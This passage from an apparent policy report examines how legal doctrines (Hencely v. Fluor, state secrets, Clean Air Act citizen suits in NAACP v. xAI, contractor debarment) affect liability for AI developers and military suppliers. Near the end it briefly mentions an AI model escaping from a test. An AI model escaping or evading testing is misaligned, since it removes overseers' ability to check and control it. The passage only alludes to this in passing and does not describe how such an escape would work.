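Until April 2026, suppliers in war zones had much broader protection in some courts. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not let people sue the government over the military's combat activities in wartime. This exception doesn't cover contractors, but in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009) the federal appeals court in Washington effectively extended it to those working under military command. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, adopted a version under which a contractor could have a case dismissed even if it had disobeyed the military.

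The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) ended that protection. In 2016, Winston Hencely, a soldier, confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The explosion killed five people and fractured Hencely's skull. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. Army investigators held Fluor primarily responsible because its lax supervision had let the man borrow the tools he used to make the bomb and move around unescorted for nearly an hour. Hencely sued under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled for Fluor because the case arose from combat.

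The Supreme Court revived his suit by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that if combat can ever block such a claim, it does so only where the military itself decided on the conduct at issue. Fluor had allegedly violated the military's instructions. The ruling also displaced the tests that appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia had used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defence contractors would reconsider their prices.

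Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the trial would end up judging the military, because Fluor would blame the Army for clearing a former Taliban member to work on the base, ask for sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. He is probably right about Fluor's defense, since the company has said it will try to blame the military. But under the majority's rule, courts still cannot hold a contractor liable for a decision the military itself made.

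In the clinic case, the two sides would argue over whose decision was at issue. The developer would say that an officer chose the target, and the survivor would reply that nobody in the military decided that the model should misread reports. *Hencely* helps the survivor if the claim is about the model's design, but much less if it is about whether the officer should have trusted the summary. An any-lawful-use term might help the developer a little, because the more freedom the military has in how it uses a model, the easier it is to call a particular use the military's decision.

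Congress could restore the protection that contractors lost. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has already passed a law limiting suits against contractors involved in atomic weapons tests.

### When the government declares the evidence secret

For classified work, the state secrets privilege probably protects suppliers more than any of these defences. It lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege, and a judge then decides whether the danger is real and whether the case can continue without the evidence. The judge may end the case if the plaintiff needs the secret material to prove the claim or the defendant needs it for a defence.

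The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows asked for the Air Force's report on the crash that killed their husbands. The Air Force refused, citing secret equipment on board. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret. That is good reason to doubt secrecy claims, but judges still defer to officials on most of them.

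*Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) shows how the state secrets privilege can protect a supplier. Five men alleged that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to secret prisons or to countries where interrogators tortured them. They sued only the company, but the government intervened and claimed the privilege. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the case by six votes to five before Jeppesen had answered the complaint. Although much about the programme was already public, the majority concluded that Jeppesen could not defend itself without risking the exposure of secrets, and suggested that the men seek compensation from the government or Congress. The dissenters wanted the trial judge to go through the evidence item by item first.

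Jeppesen did not have to show that the government had approved its work or that it had followed instructions. In the clinic case, too, the model's logs and the targeting file would be classified, so the survivor might never find out whether *Boyle* applied. But only government officials can invoke the privilege, and a developer that was feuding with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, could hardly count on them to do so.

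### Telephone companies, CACI and NSO Group

In *Hepting v. AT&T* (2006), the government could not use the state secrets privilege to end the case quickly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued on behalf of AT&T customers, alleging that the company let the NSA copy their internet traffic at a building in San Francisco. Some of the evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case on state secrets grounds, partly because officials had already acknowledged some of the surveillance.

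While the appeal was pending, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. The act required courts to dismiss such suits if the Attorney General certified one of several grounds, including that the company had acted on a written assurance that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. Judges could check, in secret, whether substantial evidence supported the certificate. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

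This is the clearest example of a shield among these cases. Congress protected the companies retroactively, and a firm that had tapped its customers' traffic for its own purposes would not have received that protection. Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith after the September 11 attacks and that punishing them would discourage cooperation in the next emergency. But large companies have lawyers who can tell them when a request looks illegal, and immunity gives the companies less reason to follow that advice.

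CACI fared much worse in court than AT&T. It supplied interrogators to the US military at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and former detainees sued it in 2008. In November 2024 a jury found it liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. According to Just Security, the jury awarded each of the three plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026.

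The plaintiffs' remaining claims all relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of international law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under that law. At most, it covers three eighteenth-century offences: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy because, among other things, it was cruel, for profit and outside any foreign state's control. Judge Quattlebaum answered in a concurring opinion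 that piracy means robbery at sea. On 30 November the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026).

CACI's escape therefore had nothing to do with its military contract, and the same rule would protect an ordinary company. The defendant in *Cisco* makes networking equipment, and the plaintiffs accused it of helping China persecute a religious group. The rule still matters for military AI because foreigners are the most likely victims of a mistaken strike. Koesters and Lemons thought the March ruling might expose the makers of AI targeting tools to claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Unless the Supreme Court takes up the CACI plaintiffs' petition and agrees with them, the survivor of the clinic strike would have to rely on state or foreign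 law.

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the phone-hacking software Pegasus to governments. WhatsApp sued it in California in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO claimed to share its government customers' immunity, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021. NSO also argued that the Pegasus code was a state secret that it could not lawfully hand over in the United States, though it was not invoking the American state secrets privilege. WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk say they won the dispute over the code.

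In 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found this excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but she also barred the company from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO asked her to suspend that order during its appeal. It argued, among other things, that the order would stop the US government from using its products, CyberScoop reported. She refused in December 2025, partly because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win, and the final judgment stood at $4,447,190 (Mealey's, 2025, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*). The appeal was still open in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief supporting the order (CPJ, 2026).

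NSO has since won two rulings. In October 2026 Hamilton declined to hold it in contempt for alleged new attacks. She found WhatsApp's evidence insufficient, after the company had limited the detail for fear that spyware makers would learn how it detects them, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. A few weeks earlier, a court had dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose employees' phones Pegasus had infected at least 226 times. Their lawyers plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. Of the plaintiffs in these two cases, only WhatsApp has beaten NSO, and its parent company, Meta, could afford years of litigation.

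### The same model in civilian hands

If the model from the clinic strike also ran a consumer chatbot that told a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the developer's defence contract should make no difference to the user's lawsuit, because no official specified or ordered that advice and it had nothing to do with combat. In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company. One example was a dairy that had to obey Pennsylvania's milk-price rules during the Second World War even when supplying soldiers on a military base. California is suing OpenAI over its safeguards despite the company's defence work. *NAACP v. xAI* is a harder case because it involves the claim that the military needs the computing power itself.

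Secret government testing could still affect a consumer's lawsuit. The NSA examines some models before their release. If it told a developer in a classified report that a model gave dangerous medical advice, a plaintiff might need that report to prove that the developer knew. The government could try to withhold the report as a state secret. If it succeeded, this would protect the developer's ordinary business as well as its military work, but only in cases where the key evidence was classified.

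The European Union draws a similar line between military and civilian uses in its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems mainly by risk. Article 2(3) excludes systems "where and in so far as" they are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army, an intelligence agency or a private company. Because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its maker, a developer cannot take its public chatbot outside the Act by also selling it to a defence ministry.

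According to the Act's introductory recitals, a company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act. If police start using a system that was built for the army, whoever puts it to that use must make sure it meets the Act's requirements. An army that adopts a civilian system does not have to follow the Act for its military use. That use is still subject to international law and the country's own rules, but those may give outsiders far less information.

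During negotiations over the Act, civil-liberties groups objected that "national security" was too open to interpretation, since each member state largely decides what its own security requires. A government could try to avoid the Act by describing a surveillance system as a security tool. The word "exclusively" limits this, because a system would lose the exclusion once police also used it for ordinary crime. Makers of general-purpose models also have separate duties under the Act when they put a model on the European market, whatever else they sell to armed forces. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was planning a formal investigation of OpenAI, despite the company's work for the Pentagon.

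## Can the military's need for computing power stop a lawsuit or override local law?

The main test so far is *NAACP v. xAI*, a pollution case in federal court in Mississippi. The NAACP, a national civil-rights organisation, wants xAI to stop running gas turbines that have no air permits. The Justice Department wants the court to dismiss the case, partly because the Pentagon uses xAI's model, Grok, in targeting. The judge has refused, but xAI has kept running the turbines while the case continues.

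### Turbines on trailers

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant that supplies it is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Under the Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it builds or operates a major source of pollution, and the permit usually comes with pollution controls. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no permits for its turbines. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the regulator considered them "mobile" because each sat on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than 12 months. Neither reason has anything to do with the armed forces.

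The number of turbines kept growing. xAI started with 18 in the summer of 2025 and had at least 27 when the NAACP sued, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP put the figure at 57 in June 2026 court filings, Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported. There were 69 by October, according to Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). By then, the regulator had let xAI run some of them for five months past the original limit because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, were late.

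The NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, an environmental law group, say the original 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in the Memphis area. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* also lists up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are potential emissions, not measurements. The nearest homes are half a mile away.

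### How private people can enforce the Clean Air Act

The NAACP is using a citizen suit, in which private people enforce a public law against a violator. Congress included this right in the Clean Air Act in 1970 for cases where regulators don't act. Plaintiffs usually have to warn the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days. During that time the EPA or the state can take over by suing the polluter and pursuing the case diligently. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) dates the NAACP's warning to 13 February 2026 and its suit to 14 April, exactly 60 days later. Neither the EPA nor the state had sued.

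The NAACP wants the court to order the turbines shut down until xAI gets permits and installs pollution controls. It also wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. None of that money would go to the NAACP. Almost all of it would go to the US Treasury, although the court can direct up to $100,000 to environmental projects.

A $45 million penalty is little more than what Anthropic pays SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for one day of computing power. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 69 turbines separately for a full year, the maximum would be about $3.1 billion, but many of them have not run that long and judges seldom impose the maximum. The shutdown order is probably a bigger threat to a company in a hurry to train models.

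### What the Pentagon told the court

On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it permanently. The department attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, about the harm a shutdown would do to the state's economy.

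Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said that only four top-quality proprietary models could support national-security work, and that Grok was one of just three suitable for critical operations on both Secret and Top Secret networks. During Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley warned that many military tools would suffer severely if a shortage of energy or reserve computing power kept the Pentagon from deploying and upgrading the government version of Grok.

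Reporters who used FOIA got little about what the models do in combat, yet the government volunteered Grok's role in the Iran war to help xAI in a dispute about air permits. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, treated that role as a revelation.

The declaration is a weak reason, though, to keep these turbines running without permits. The passages the Justice Department quoted do not give the share of Colossus 2 used for military work. SpaceX also has enough computing power to rent a large amount to Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded. The government could reply that the capacity is not interchangeable or that it needs a reserve for emergencies, but it would have to show this. The NAACP is also asking xAI to get permits and controls, not to close the data centre permanently.

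Nobody has cross-examined Stanley on these points. The Justice Department argued that a judge may not review its reasons for dropping an enforcement case, so it didn't ask the court to decide whether the military needed the turbines.

### The government's constitutional argument

The Justice Department's main argument is a serious one about who gets to enforce federal law. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. That includes deciding when not to punish a violation. The government says a civil penalty paid to the Treasury is a public fine, so a private group that seeks one over the president's objection is doing the president's job without answering to voters. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar complaint in a 2000 dissent, warning that such a group becomes "a self-appointed mini-EPA".

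The government distinguishes the NAACP's Clean Air Act suit from ordinary private lawsuits because the NAACP would not receive the fines. Someone who sues an employer for discrimination, by contrast, can get back pay or a job, and a business can recover its losses from a price-fixing cartel. The False Claims Act is a closer comparison. It lets private people sue contractors who defraud the government and keep part of the money. But it also expressly lets the government dismiss the case, and the Clean Air Act doesn't.

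So the Justice Department asked the court to read a similar power into the Clean Air Act, which lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right". The department argues that an intervener has the rights of an original party, and that the ordinary rules of procedure let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. Without this power, it argues, the president could stop a private enforcement case only by bringing a public one, which would be an odd way to exercise the power not to prosecute.

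The Justice Department's argument is weakest on the shutdown order. Permits and pollution controls would protect people who breathe the air near Southaven, so that part of the case looks a lot like traditional private relief. The department answered that its right to dismiss the penalty claims extends to the whole suit. That helps xAI, but it means neighbours could not get cleaner air through the suit because of a dispute over who collects fines.

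The argument also has little to do with the military. If it is right, the government could end a citizen suit against a paint factory for any policy reason. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* calls the theory novel and lists national security as just one ground for using it, alongside federal priorities, the judgement of state regulators and the public interest. Several other environmental laws, including the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, have similar provisions. As with the state secrets privilege, a military supplier would get this protection only if the administration wanted to give it.

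### Why the judge let the case continue

Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion on 19 October, allowing the EPA's administrator to join the case but not to end it. The Justice Department had left the administrator out of its motion, apparently by mistake, and corrected this in July, according to Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*.

Brown reasoned that Congress had meant to let people sue even when federal and state officials decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason". Congress had also specified how officials could block such a suit, by starting their own case and pursuing it diligently, but the EPA had brought no case against xAI. In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the administrator take over claims for penalties. Brown thought this showed, at most, that some members of Congress at the time believed the administrator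 lacked the power to end a citizen's claim (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

She found the national-security rationale irrelevant to the motion, but did not find that Stanley was wrong. She had to decide whether the Act let the government end the suit at all, and the Justice Department itself had insisted that the court not examine its reasons.

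Before ruling, Brown said in an August conference call that she intended to deny the dismissal. The government appealed on 18 September to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, treating her delay in ruling as a refusal. Brown later called the appeal premature because her remarks had not been a ruling. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI told the appeals court that the military relied on Grok for targeting, but the court refused to pause the case.

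On 23 October, four days after Brown's ruling, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the case cannot continue over the government's objection, and to order the NAACP to pay the government's costs. Brown had just rejected that argument, so the claim looks like preparation for a proper appeal.

A week later, on 30 October, Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. xAI had gone further than the government and argued that the whole citizen-suit provision was unconstitutional. Brown answered that people who bring these suits act on their own behalf and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves, so they are not using the president's power. Her reasoning follows the Supreme Court's view that a fine can help a polluter's neighbours by deterring further pollution, even if the Treasury keeps the money. Brown also held that the turbines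 are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and that the state regulator's contrary opinion does not bind the court.

That ruling removes one of xAI's main defences, but Brown has not yet found that the company broke the law. If she does, xAI's reliance on the regulator could still reduce the penalty, because the Act requires courts to consider good faith.

The government has a real chance on appeal. In a 2024 case against ExxonMobil, eight Fifth Circuit judges signed an opinion warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role in prosecution. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the United States supported that suit, but it opposes this one. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can go ahead despite an agency's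 inaction, even when a state agency has approved the conduct.

Military need could also matter more at the next stage, because a judge considering a preliminary injunction must weigh the public interest. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the sonar could harm whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits, giving great weight to senior officers' statements about the training they needed. xAI's position is weaker than the Navy's was, because it is a private supplier that could apply for permits. Still, a judge who thinks Stanley's declaration is irrelevant to a motion to dismiss may have to take it seriously before ordering a shutdown.

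### Delay as protection

More than six months after the NAACP sued, a court was willing to hear its case but had not imposed a penalty or ordered a shutdown. Brown had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August, but the request was still pending two months later. Meanwhile, xAI kept running the turbines and added dozens more. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage that the group says shows unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits.

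The Pentagon is only partly to blame for this. The state's exemption let the turbines start, xAI filed its own motion to dismiss, and federal lawsuits are slow anyway. But the government's motion raised a difficult constitutional question for the judge, and the early appeal added another court where both sides could argue.

Delay is particularly useful to xAI because the turbines are temporary. If the permitted turbines arrive before Brown rules on a shutdown, xAI will have had the power when it needed it, and an order to stop would not undo people's exposure to the pollution. Penalties can keep accumulating while a violation continues, but delay lets a company treat them as a cost of getting a data centre running sooner.

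The novelty of the government's argument suggests that an ordinary company would not have got the same help, and the Justice Department cited Grok's military role among its reasons. But it also cited the president's energy policy and his aim of American dominance in AI, neither of which depends on a defence contract. Musk's political connections further complicate the comparison with an ordinary company. The safest reading is that the military tie gave officials a better reason to intervene for a company they may have wanted to help anyway.

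In June, some residents filed a separate class action over the turbines' noise, which they say damages their property values and quality of life. The Justice Department says suits for compensation generally raise no Article II problem, so even a complete victory for the government over the NAACP should not affect the class action.

### Emergency powers that Congress has already written

Congress has given presidents several powers to put energy or defence ahead of ordinary rules, mostly with conditions and time limits. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the president may exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years at a time, after finding that the necessary technology is unavailable and that the exemption serves national security. Trump used this power in 2025 for coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, among others. An exemption would not resolve all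 of the NAACP's claims against xAI, which also concern construction permits and the state's air plan. The Justice Department did not cite this power in the June motion.

The emergency power in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is stronger. The energy secretary can order a power plant to run when electricity is short, and if obeying the order forces a company to break an environmental rule, the company is protected from liability, including in citizen suits. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used this power repeatedly to keep old power stations open, beginning with a coal plant in Michigan. The administration has cited growing demand from AI data centres as one reason the orders are needed. The orders support AI only indirectly, because they keep power on the grid for every customer.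 Using the same power to excuse a private plant built for one data centre would stretch the statute, but the argument would have some basis in its text.

Under Trump's order of July 2025, a data centre project can qualify for faster federal permits if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or it protects national security. The first two tests cover most large AI projects, so few developers would need a military reason. The order cannot repeal the Clean Air Act or grant a county zoning permit.

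Federal land offers developers a better way around local objections, because local zoning generally has little force there. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited companies to propose data centres on about 3,100 acres at five bases. Developers would still need air permits, but neighbours could no longer rely on a council vote, which has stopped many private projects. On a base, they might also find it harder to see what is being built.

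Under the Defense Production Act, a supplier that receives a priority order from the government must generally accept it and fill it before its commercial orders, and the Act protects the supplier from damages and penalties that result from complying. A military data centre could therefore get transformers or chips ahead of a hospital. A priority order for turbines would speed up their delivery, but it wouldn't by itself permit anyone to run them without pollution controls. The Act's best-known uses in AI have been different. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, relied on the Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

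### How often local opposition succeeds

Local governments have stopped many data centres despite this support. According to Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, local opposition blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In the next three months, it counted $98 billion blocked or delayed. The news outlet Heatmap counted only cancellations after local opposition and found at least 25 in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024.

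These counts exaggerate what opponents achieve. Developers announce large sums that they may never spend, drop projects for several reasons at once, and often move a rejected project somewhere else. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the site city water. The developer changed the cooling design and pursued the project outside the city. Even so, the figures suggest that the race for AI has not made data centres immune to local opposition.

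Local disputes over data centres are mostly about water, noise, electricity bills and farmland, and national security rarely decides them. A dispute in Chandler, Arizona, came closer to testing federal pressure. In October 2025 Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who co-chairs an industry group for AI infrastructure, told the city's planning commission that Washington would soon take such decisions away from cities, so Chandler should approve a proposed AI data centre while it could still set conditions. The city council unanimously rejected the proposal that December. When Trump moved against state AI laws the same month, his plan exempted most rules on where data centres can be built.

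Ordinary property law worked better for a project linked to OpenAI, whose developer did not need a declaration from the Pentagon. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data centre that became part of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and others. The developer sued within days, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township, which could not easily afford a long court fight, settled the next month and allowed the project.

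## Are important military contractors punished less than other firms?

Most research on how the US government punishes military contractors concerns procurement fraud, such as inflating costs or delivering inferior parts. Large contractors seem to suffer less for it than small ones. However, the victim of this fraud is the government itself, which can choose to forgive a supplier it needs. The people who complain about AI developers are mostly users, neighbours and state officials, who have no such reason to be lenient. Much less research covers contractors that harm outsiders.

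### Fraud against the government

*Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) examined 249 cases of alleged fraud at 98 companies between 1983 and 1995. It measured how share prices moved around press releases about the allegations and any later indictments, suspensions or fines. A fall in the price shows roughly how much investors expect the case to cost the company, including lost contracts. According to *Fraud in the DoD* (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by two Air Force fraud investigators, the study found that share prices moved significantly at companies outside the top 100 defence contractors but not at those inside it. Investors apparently expected the big contractors to keep their government business but doubted that some of the small ones would survive.

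Firm size, rather than leniency, could explain part of this gap. A $50 million penalty is 5% of the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.1% of a $50 billion one, so shareholders might notice the penalty only at the smaller firm.

Share prices also reflect only what investors expect agencies to do. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examines what agencies did after 296 whistleblower allegations between 2000 and 2012. The whistleblowers had sued under the False Claims Act and could receive up to 30% of any money the government recovered. The study covers a four-year period around each court filing. Because the suits came at different times, it compares the change in an accused firm's contracts with the change at firms that had not been accused at that point.

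Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused firms, but they replaced about 14% of "cost-plus" contracts with fixed-price ones. A cost-plus contract reimburses whatever costs the supplier reports and adds a profit, so a dishonest supplier can exploit it more easily than a fixed-price contract, which makes the supplier pay for any overrun. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that agencies cut the value of their contracts with a firm by about 15% after an investigation ended in a settlement.

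This looks more like caution by agencies than immunity for contractors. The government does not pursue most whistleblower cases, so an agency that dropped every accused firm would punish many for claims that came to nothing. The 15% cut is a real penalty, but a firm that has just settled a fraud case still keeps most of its business with the agency. The study covers the whole federal government, and its averages do not show whether agencies went easier on suppliers they could not replace.

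McLaughlin and Rowe examined whether fines deter contractors from committing fraud again. They counted 511 fraud cases at 96 contractors from 1995 to 2018, with $13.5 billion in fines, and found little or no relationship between a company's fines and its later fraud.

That finding is shakier than the totals suggest. The statistical tests cover only 2012 to 2017. The cases come from a database kept by a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The database also includes other kinds of misconduct, so some of the 511 cases may not be procurement fraud. The thesis also lists 213 cases of a firm committing fraud in a given year, out of 1,021 observations, or about 21%. The average of its fraud variable should equal that share, but it is given as 78%, which is close to the share of observations without fraud, so the variable may be coded backwards.

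Their simple totals are more useful. The ten largest defence contractors together paid about $7.4 billion in penalties over 24 years, or roughly $308 million a year. That yearly average is 0.2% of the $155 billion in contracts they won in fiscal year 2018. McKesson, a drug distributor, paid more than a quarter of the penalties. So even if all these penalties were fair, a large arms maker could treat them as a minor business expense.

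### Debarment in practice

Losing access to government contracts would hurt a military supplier much more than a fine of that size. Officials can suspend a firm, usually for up to 12 months, if they have "adequate evidence" of misconduct. They can also debar it, generally for up to three years and often after a conviction. Officially, both measures exist to protect the government from untrustworthy suppliers, not to punish them. But if the Navy debars a dishonest shipbuilder, it may have no other company that can build its ships.

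*Defense Contracting Fraud* (Aftergood, 2019), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that 1,087 defendants, including 409 businesses, were convicted in defence contracting fraud cases between 2013 and 2017. The article notes that the Department of Defense report behind these figures named only nine firms that officials had debarred or suspended. The full count is higher, since the armed services exclude hundreds of firms and individuals in a typical year, but most of those are small.

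Over the same five years, the Department awarded more than $334 billion in contracts to companies with a record of fraud charges, fines, convictions or settlements, which shows that such a record rarely keeps a company from winning new contracts. McLaughlin and Rowe misread this figure as the value of contracts that fraud "permeated", but most of the work may have been honest.

When officials exclude a large contractor, they can do so with little effect on its business. In 1989 they debarred Boeing's Washington office for mishandling Pentagon planning documents, but that office supplied no goods or services to the government. General Dynamics received $892.2 million in new contracts on the day its suspension ended in 1985.

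Sometimes the government does not exclude a contractor at all. In 2015 the defence contractor L-3 Communications paid $25.6 million to settle a case over defective gun sights. It admitted that it had known for several years that the sights failed in cold or humid conditions and had not told the government. Soldiers relied on the sights, but the government brought no criminal charges and did not suspend or debar the company, according to POGO's *Drawing a Bead on Contractor Misconduct*. Only about 7% of the resolved cases in POGO's database were criminal prosecutions. The government had, however, briefly suspended one of L-3's units in 2010 for allegedly spying on a military computer network.

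The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over usage terms, not a finding of fraud, so the exclusion is weak evidence of how the Department would treat a dishonest AI supplier.

### Why large contractors might get off lightly

There are at least four possible reasons for this pattern, and only some of them involve national security.

The first possible reason for leniency is that the government depends on the supplier. If this is the main reason, officials should be most lenient with the firms that are hardest to replace. A top-100 ranking by contract value identifies these firms poorly, because a small company may make the only part that fits a submarine, while many companies can deliver medicines. Dependence matters most for AI developers because a military contract can create it directly. The Pentagon's AI chief made such a claim about Grok in the xAI case.

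Political influence protects companies in other industries too. *Negation of Sanctions* links political contributions to lighter penalties for executives who committed fraud, including less time in prison, and finds that the link depends on whether the money went to powerful politicians. The study covers such executives in general, not those at defence firms specifically. Military suppliers may have extra influence because their factories provide jobs in many congressional districts. AI developers have fewer factories but can afford many lobbyists.

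Better lawyers could also explain some of the difference, since a large company can negotiate a civil settlement where a small one might face a trial it cannot afford.

Finally, large contractors may commit less serious offences. A company with thousands of contracts will have some billing disputes and accounting errors, while a small firm that attracts prosecutors may have been dishonest from the start. If so, lighter punishment would be fair. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare similar offences by firms of similar size that differ in how easily the government could replace them, which the share-price comparison does not do.

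### Is workplace safety a better comparison?

Workplace safety violations resemble the complaints against AI developers more than fraud does, because they harm people rather than the Pentagon's budget. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, is part of the Labor Department and does not need the contractors' weapons. If it punished military suppliers less than other firms, that would be better evidence that national-security ties protect companies than leniency over fraud would be.

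Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026), in *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, found that OSHA carried out less discretionary oversight of defence contractors with fixed-price work and more of those with cost-plus work. They argue that OSHA worries less about opportunism among fixed-price suppliers because the Pentagon vets them thoroughly before the award and sets their budgets in advance. Companies with cost-plus contracts have more freedom and less reason to control their costs, so OSHA watches them more closely.

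A military contract can lead to more or less oversight, depending on its type. But the study compares different kinds of defence work, so it does not establish whether a military supplier gets less oversight than an ordinary manufacturer.

Together with Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result, this suggests that if agencies move a firm accused of fraud onto fixed-price contracts, they might unintentionally reduce the attention it gets from safety inspectors. Nobody appears to have tested this. OpenAI's 2025 award was also for a fixed amount, but an AI regulator would have little reason to treat that as a sign of safety, because a price agreed in advance doesn't indicate whether a model will escape from a test.

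GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2019) examined 192 selected companies with defence contracts in manufacturing or construction and found that federal or state inspectors had visited 106 of them between 2013 and 2017. The inspectors cited 83 for at least one violation and 52 for a serious one. Inspectors therefore do cite military suppliers, but GAO did not compare these companies with similar firms that had no defence work.

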